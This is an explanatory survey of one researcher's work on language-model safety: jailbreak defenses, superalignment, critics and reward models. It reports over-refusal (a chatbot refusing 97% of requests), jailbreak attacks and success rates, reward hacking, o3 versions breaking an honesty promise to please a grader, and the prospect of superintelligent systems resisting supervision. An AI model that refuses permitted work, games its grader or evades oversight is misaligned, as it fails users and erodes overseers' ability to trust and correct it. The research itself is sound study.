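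Qwen3Guard also shows that rewarding a chatbot only for safe responses can make it refuse most requests. The Qwen Team trained a small chatbot with a reward for every response that Qwen3Guard classified as safe. An independent detector then rated 100% of its responses safe, up from 65%, but the chatbot refused 97% of requests, up from 13%. A second reward that also counted helpfulness reduced refusals to 5%, with 98% of responses still safe.

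### Goal prioritization

Helpfulness and safety also conflict in jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model give answers that its safety training should prevent. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), with Ke as third of six authors, argued in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks Through Goal Prioritization* that this conflict is a main reason jailbreaks work. Developers train a chatbot to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, but rarely teach it which goal comes first. The chatbot learns to refuse a plainly harmful question because it has seen similar ones in training, but when the same question is placed inside unfamiliar instructions, it may follow them.

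The proposed defense is to tell the model that safety comes before helpfulness. In the simpler version, which needs no training, a developer adds this instruction to the prompt, followed by two examples: a harmless question with a full answer and a harmful one with a refusal. Before each answer, the model writes a short note on whether the request conflicts with the priority, and the developer can hide this note from users.

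The other version trains the model to follow a stated order of priorities. Each harmful question appears twice in the training data, once with an instruction to put safety first and a refusal, and once with an instruction to put helpfulness first and a harmful answer. The data includes both orders because a model trained only on safety-first examples could ignore the instruction and still give the right output. In use, the developer always adds the safety-first instruction. The model has also learned to give harmful answers when told to put helpfulness first, so the method is suitable only where outsiders cannot change the instruction.

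The group tested the defense with 1,000 prompts, made by combining 50 jailbreaks with 20 harmful questions. The attack success rate is the share of these prompts that obtained a harmful answer. The table shows results for the version without training. It also shows the model's win rate on two sets of ordinary questions, as a measure of helpfulness.

| Model | Attack success | Win rate, AlpacaEval | Win rate, Vicuna questions |
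|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 66.4% → 3.6% | 97% → 96% | 96% → 88% |
| GPT-4 | 48.3% → 3.1% | 98% → 98% | 96% → 93% |
| Vicuna-7B | 57.8% → 35.0% | 78% → 68% | 73% → 50% |
| Vicuna-33B | 68.2% → 19.2% | 95% → 92% | 93% → 83% |
| Llama2-13B-Chat | 21.0% → 2.5% | 91% → 81% | 91% → 74% |

The defense worked very well on ChatGPT and GPT-4, with a modest loss of helpfulness. The trade-off was poor for Vicuna-7B, which became noticeably less helpful and still gave harmful answers to a third of the attacks. Attacks adapted to the defense raised the success rate against ChatGPT from 3.6% to 7.8%, which is still low.

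Training Llama2-13B with goal prioritization cut attack success to 6.6%, compared with 71.0% for a model trained only on harmless questions. Ordinary safety training, with jailbreaks and refusals among the examples, cut it to 20.3%, so goal prioritization accounts for about 14 points of the reduction. Without any jailbreaks in the training data, attack success was 56.8% with ordinary safety training and 34.0% with goal prioritization.

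Zhang and colleagues also concluded that stronger models are both more exposed to jailbreaks and easier to defend, because they are better at following both attackers' and defenders' instructions. There is good evidence that stronger models are easier to defend. The defense stopped 39% of otherwise successful attacks on Vicuna-7B, 72% on Vicuna-33B and 94% on GPT-4. The evidence that they are more exposed is weaker. Larger Vicuna models were easier to jailbreak, but GPT-4 resisted more attacks than ChatGPT did, and the two sizes of Llama 2 were about equally vulnerable.

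All of these models are now old, but researchers still compare other defenses with goal prioritization. *Reasoned Safety Alignment*, a 2025 paper on a newer defense, reprints the goal prioritization prompt. In a broad comparison of defenses, *SoK* (2026) reports that goal prioritization lowered the average attack success rate on Llama-3.1-8B from 34.0% to 6.2%. It also raised the share of harmless but dangerous-sounding questions that the model at least partly refused from 8.0% to 17.6%, and lowered the quality score of its answers to those questions from 76.0% to 63.2%.

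Self-Reminder, an older and simpler defense that reminds the model to avoid harmful content, did almost as well in the same comparison. It lowered the attack success rate to 6.4% and kept the quality score at 75.3%, but caused slightly more refusals, at 22.0%. In 2023 it had been far behind, leaving ChatGPT with an attack success rate of 28.1%. Stating the order of the goals seems to matter less for this newer model than it did for ChatGPT.

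### Safe Unlearning

Jailbreak prompts vary widely, but many aim at the same few harmful answers, so Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *From Theft to Bomb-Making*, tried to make those answers unlikely. Ke is fourth of the eight authors. Their method, Safe Unlearning, makes known harmful answers less likely and refusals more likely, and keeps training the model on ordinary conversations so that it stays useful. After training on only 100 harmful questions, with no jailbreaks among them, attack success on different harmful questions fell from over 70% to under 10%. The researchers attribute this to similarities between harmful answers, which often share steps and phrasing.

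Safe Unlearning again increased over-refusal, from 4.0% to 29.6% on Llama-3.1. Circuit Breaker, an existing method, protected that model about as well in the same test, with an over-refusal rate of only 5.2%. Zhang and colleagues call Safe Unlearning a lightweight extension of earlier work and present the spread of its protection to unseen questions as their main finding. *JPU* (2026) reports that its newer unlearning method had lower attack success rates than Safe Unlearning in nearly all of its tests.

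## Views on superalignment and the newer critics, 2024 to 2026

The safety work of 2023 and 2024 relied on people who could recognize a harmful answer. Superalignment concerns models so capable that their supervisors can no longer do this reliably. Ke's published views on the problem come from papers, mainly a December 2024 position paper by Minlie Huang, Yingkang Wang, Shiyao Cui, Ke and Jie Tang, which presents their joint views.

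### Learning from unreliable labels

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models*, take the term "superalignment" from OpenAI but define it as a machine-learning problem. Ordinary training assumes that its labels are correct. It treats each next word in an example answer as the right one, and the answer people preferred as the better one. Both assumptions fail once a task is too hard for experts to label or the model is more capable than they are. Superalignment then means learning from noisy labels, at a scale that human experts could not supply.

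Some evidence suggests that a strong model can learn from a weaker teacher. In an experiment the paper describes, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on labels from a GPT-2-level model. The trained model performed somewhere between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, well above its teacher but below what GPT-4 could do.

The five authors propose a loop of three models. An attacker writes questions that the learner is likely to get wrong, the learner answers, and a critic explains what is good or bad about each answer. The learner uses this feedback to improve, and human experts supervise only a small share of cases. All three can be versions of the same model.

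The paper has no worked example, but a real mistake by the small model Mistral-7B, recorded in the AutoDetect study described below, can illustrate how the loop might run:

1. The attacker asks for Python code that imports all the functions from the "os" module and returns the current working directory.
2. The learner writes "import os", which loads the module without importing its functions individually.
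3. The critic points to that line and suggests "from os import *" at the top of the file.
4. The learner corrects the program and trains on the correction.
5. The attacker tries harder questions about imports.

A programmer could check a few of the critic's comments, but the paper leaves open when people should step in. Huang and colleagues expect the loop to be feasible in mathematics and programming but very difficult to run smoothly in general.

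They also warn that a critic may hallucinate or give an unfaithful explanation, and that misleading evaluations can lead to reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores without doing what people wanted. Models that train repeatedly on their own output also tend to lose variety, and one study they cite found that fresh data slowed this loss but did not stop it. Using one model in all three roles could worsen these problems, because the attacker may never test for the mistakes that the critic cannot detect.

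### Tests, harms and human values

Huang and colleagues argue that fixed benchmarks are poorly suited to superhuman models. The questions can leak into training data and inflate the scores of later models, and a test built around a list of tasks finds weaknesses only in those tasks. They want benchmarks that change quickly and keep exposing new faults.

The paper also separates low-order from high-order safety problems. Discrimination, privacy violations and misinformation are low-order, because signs of them appear in the text. Deliberate deception and the manipulation of people's beliefs are high-order, and may take long-term evaluation to detect. Ke's later critics, like ShieldLM, grade what is visible in an answer, so high-order problems have received less attention.

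Another aim is to align models with the values of several cultures and countries at once, whereas most earlier work took a single perspective. The authors suggest training for several objectives together, but they do not explain what a model should do when two cultures' values conflict, which is arguably the harder problem.

Huang and colleagues treat human values as the target and people mainly as occasional supervisors. Another group of Chinese researchers gives people a larger role. In *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society*, Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) want people to keep the final decision, but also to change their own values as AI develops. Humans and superintelligent systems would eventually shape shared values together.

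The two papers agree about automated testing and correction. However, Zeng and colleagues object that a superintelligent system might resist supervision and have no reason to remain a learner. This is a real gap in the three-model loop. They propose giving AI self-awareness and empathy while people can still control it. This proposal is much less developed than the loop, and they do not say who prevails if an AI that helps shape the values disagrees with the people who make the final decision.

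### AutoDetect as an attacker

*AutoDetect* (Cheng, Lu and colleagues, 2024), which the position paper cites, was an early version of the attacker. Ke was the fourth of its nine authors. It divides the work among three agents run by language models. An examiner splits a subject such as Python programming into topics. A questioner starts with five questions on each topic, then uses the tested model's worst answers to write new ones. An assessor studies the failures and suggests further topics. GPT-4 wrote the reference answers and scored the responses out of 10, with 3 or less counting as a failure.

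Llama 2 7B failed 69.0% of the questions, GPT-3.5 failed 36.1%, and the best of the ten models, Llama 3 70B, failed 21.5%. The questions were designed to find weak spots, so these are not ordinary error rates. Annotators checked a sample of 150 cases and agreed with GPT-4's verdicts on 88.7% of them, so some reported failures were probably correct answers.

Training on the questions also raised Llama 2 7B's score on IFEval, a test of how well models follow instructions that a program can check, from 32.3% to 42.5%. Training on data from Self-Instruct, a method that does not look for a model's weaknesses, raised it only to 35.7%.

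But the models were learning from the answers of GPT-4, which was much stronger than Llama 2, whereas superalignment requires weaker supervisors to align stronger models. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that weaknesses become much harder to find when the tested model is as capable as the agents testing it, and that a model testing itself may overrate its own answers.

### Helping people repair a model's code

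Scalable oversight means helping weaker overseers supervise tasks that are too hard for them to judge unaided. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming*, tried this with incorrect programs written by GPT-4. They split a long program into short functions with clear jobs so that a person could find the bug more easily. The split program had to give the same outputs as the original on the test cases, so the bug remained. Ke is the third of six authors and a corresponding author with Huang.

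Some ways of splitting a program help more than others. The researchers measured the value of each one by watching people repair the code:

V = ∫₀ᵀ q(t) dt

where q(t) is the share of test cases that the program passes after t minutes of repair, and T is the time limit. As an invented example, suppose a program starts out passing 40% of its tests and the limit is 30 minutes. If someone fixes it completely after 10 minutes, V is 0.4 × 10 + 1 × 20 = 24. If the fix takes 20 minutes, V is 18. GPT-4 then received a few pairs of better and worse splits, with programmers' comments on them, and used these to criticize, revise and rank new ones.

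Thirty programmers took part, for a total of 177 hours. Eleven were experts, including six medalists from national or international programming olympiads. On 30 test problems, the split programs raised the share that non-experts repaired completely from 30.0% to 63.3%, and the share for experts from 56.7% to 90%. Non-experts therefore solved more than twice as many problems with the split programs, a gain of 33.3 percentage points that the paper incorrectly describes as "33.3% more problems". They also slightly outperformed experts who had no help.

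When people compared two splits without repairing the code, they picked the more helpful one 49.5% of the time, no better than chance. GPT-4 picked it 78.1% of the time after seeing the examples.

This is the most direct evidence in Ke's work that AI can help people supervise a task they find difficult. The experiment is still some way from supervising superhuman AI, because the non-experts were competent programmers, the test cases showed whether a repair had worked, and Wen and colleagues did not try programs with subtle errors that people tend to overlook.

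### Rewarding critiques that work

CritiqueLLM's feedback had made ChatGPT's answers worse in logic and mathematics. Refinement-oriented Critique Optimization (RCO) deals with this by training a critic on the effects of its feedback. Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, with Ke as fourth of 11 authors, gave each critique to the model that had written the original answer and asked for five revisions. A judge model, Qwen-2.5-72B, compared each revision with the original. The critique's reward, called its utility, is

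CU = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₅) / 5

where s is 1 if the judge prefers the revision, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if it prefers the original. If three revisions are better, one ties and one is worse, the utility is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0) / 5 = 0.7. The judge made every comparison in both orders, because such models can favor whichever answer comes first.

Training moves the critic toward a target distribution in which each critique's old probability is multiplied by exp(CU/β), where CU is the critique's utility, and then rescaled. The constant β controls how strongly utility counts. If β were 0.5, for example, the multiplier for a critique with a utility of 0.7 would be about 2.7 times the multiplier for one with a utility of 0.2.

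The best evidence for RCO comes from questions with known answers. The table shows how often answers were correct, averaged over the models that wrote and revised them. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, MATH harder ones, and MBPP short Python programming tasks.

| Critic | GSM8K | MATH | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original answers) | 42.1% | 17.1% | 35.8% |
| Llama 3 8B, untrained | 58.1% | 25.4% | 39.3% |
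| Llama 3 8B, trained on preferred critiques | 60.8% | 21.9% | 39.0% |
| Llama 3 8B with RCO | 71.0% | 32.3% | 41.1% |
| Llama 3 70B, untrained | 76.1% | 36.9% | 41.6% |

RCO brought the small critic much closer in performance to one almost nine times its size. Training on the critiques that a judge liked best helped far less, and made the critic's feedback on MATH worse. Human evaluators also found that a better-liked critique did not necessarily lead to a better revision. Together with the programming study, this suggests that an assistant should learn from the results of its help, since people's impressions of that help can be misleading.

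Yu and colleagues trained only the critic, not the model that uses its advice. They also measured only one round of revision, and further rounds may not help. *MACBench*, a 2026 paper in the ACL Anthology co-authored by Ke, tested coding agents on web applications whose requirements kept changing. Error messages from running the code raised the share of requirements met by 10.4% on average, but too many repair attempts often made the final application worse.

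### IF-CRITIC

A request such as "write three formal paragraphs and mention the price" contains several instructions, and one overall score doesn't show which of them an answer missed. In *IF-CRITIC*, Wen, Niu and colleagues (2025), with Ke as fourth of nine authors, built a critic that works through a checklist of requirements. One model turns the request into the checklist, and IF-CRITIC then explains and judges each item in a single pass, which takes less computation than calling a large model once per item.

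DeepSeek-R1 wrote five critiques of each answer in the training data. Two other models removed critiques with wrong or inconsistent explanations, and Python scripts counted words and characters, which language models do badly. The researchers kept a verdict only if at least 75% of the remaining critiques agreed on it, and they paired it with the explanation most similar to the others. They used part of this data to train a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, which is much smaller than DeepSeek-R1.

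In a second stage, the new critic wrote ten critiques of each answer in the rest of the data. The researchers took critiques with wrong verdicts, corrected only the faulty items, and trained the critic to prefer the corrected versions, so that it could learn where it had gone wrong.

The next table shows how well the critics detected when answers violated requirements on four test sets. The F1 score penalizes both missed violations and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1. The last column also includes the scores for requirements that the answers followed. For Gemini-3-Pro and o4-mini, the table shows results with whichever of two prompts gave the better average.

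| Critic | EvalCritic | CFBench | TRACE | Multi-IF | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IF-CRITIC | 0.806 | 0.785 | 0.739 | 0.844 | 0.866 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 0.744 | 0.794 | 0.704 | 0.898 | 0.857 |
| o4-mini | 0.753 | 0.761 | 0.639 | 0.900 | 0.849 |

IF-CRITIC's lead over Gemini-3-Pro is small and depends on EvalCritic, the group's own test set. Without EvalCritic, Gemini-3-Pro would average 0.871 and IF-CRITIC 0.865, which is still impressive for a model small enough that a research group can run it on its own.

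The researchers also used IF-CRITIC to train other models by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and becomes more likely to give those that earn a high reward. The reward was the share of requirements that IF-CRITIC judged an answer to satisfy. This training raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on the first turn of Multi-IF conversations from 76.1% to 81.9%, compared with 78.6% when the larger QwQ-32B gave the rewards. Training with QwQ-32B also took about three times as long per step. Multi-IF uses code to check the answers, so the improvement cannot come merely from learning what a language-model judge rates highly.

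### Testing the judges and replacing fixed tests

A critic used for training has to rank several answers to the same request, because the model being trained improves by moving toward the better ones. *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026), on which Ke is sixth of eight authors, tested 22 judges on this using 842 instructions with about seven answers each. One answer counted as better only if it met every requirement that the other met and at least one more. Human annotators then checked each preference.

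Gemini-3-Pro ranked the answers best, with a Kendall correlation of 0.609, compared with 0.755 for people. GPT-5.1 reached 0.525 and DeepSeek-V3.2 0.395, while no dedicated reward model scored above 0.2. Judges were much better at confirming that an answer met a requirement than at detecting that it did not. DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, scored 0.882 at confirming and 0.496 at detecting failures. Judges were also worse at ranking answers from stronger models, which is a bad sign for superalignment. The 22 judges did not include IF-CRITIC.

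Ke's most direct response to the problem of fixed benchmarks is *DyBenchEval*, a 2026 paper in the ACL Anthology with Ke as first of ten authors. In dynamic benchmarking, language models write new test questions so that the tested models cannot have seen them in training. *DyBenchEval* measures how well models write these tests across four domains and seven tasks, checking whether the questions and answers are coherent, correct and varied enough. An attacker's questions need the same qualities. The 11 models in the study had deficiencies across domains and tasks, so it is too early to leave test writing entirely to them.

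### Models that learn to please their grader

A model trained with an accurate critic can still learn the wrong goal. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model on invented documents containing opposite claims about what its grader rewards. If the copies then behave differently, the model's behavior depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

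The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one test, the model had promised to be honest but could complete a coding task only by breaking the promise. A late version broke it 87% of the time if the documents had taught it that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% if they had taught it that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. During training, the model had become much more sensitive to its grader. The same trend appeared on average across 14 coding tests, though its strength varied.

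A model trained with IF-CRITIC could similarly learn to satisfy the critic instead of the user. Both goals lead to the same answers when the critic is right, but the answers can differ when it misses a violation, which IF-RewardBench found to be a common weakness of judges. A more accurate critic would leave fewer mistakes to exploit, but the model could still be optimizing for its judgments.

There is no direct evidence that IF-CRITIC has had this effect. The models trained with it had only 7 or 8 billion parameters and may lack the knowledge of their training needed to pursue a grader's approval deliberately. One of them became better at following instructions, as its higher Multi-IF scores show, but the scores cannot explain why. Højmark and colleagues' method of teaching two copies of a model opposite beliefs, in this case about what the critic accepts, could help to find out.
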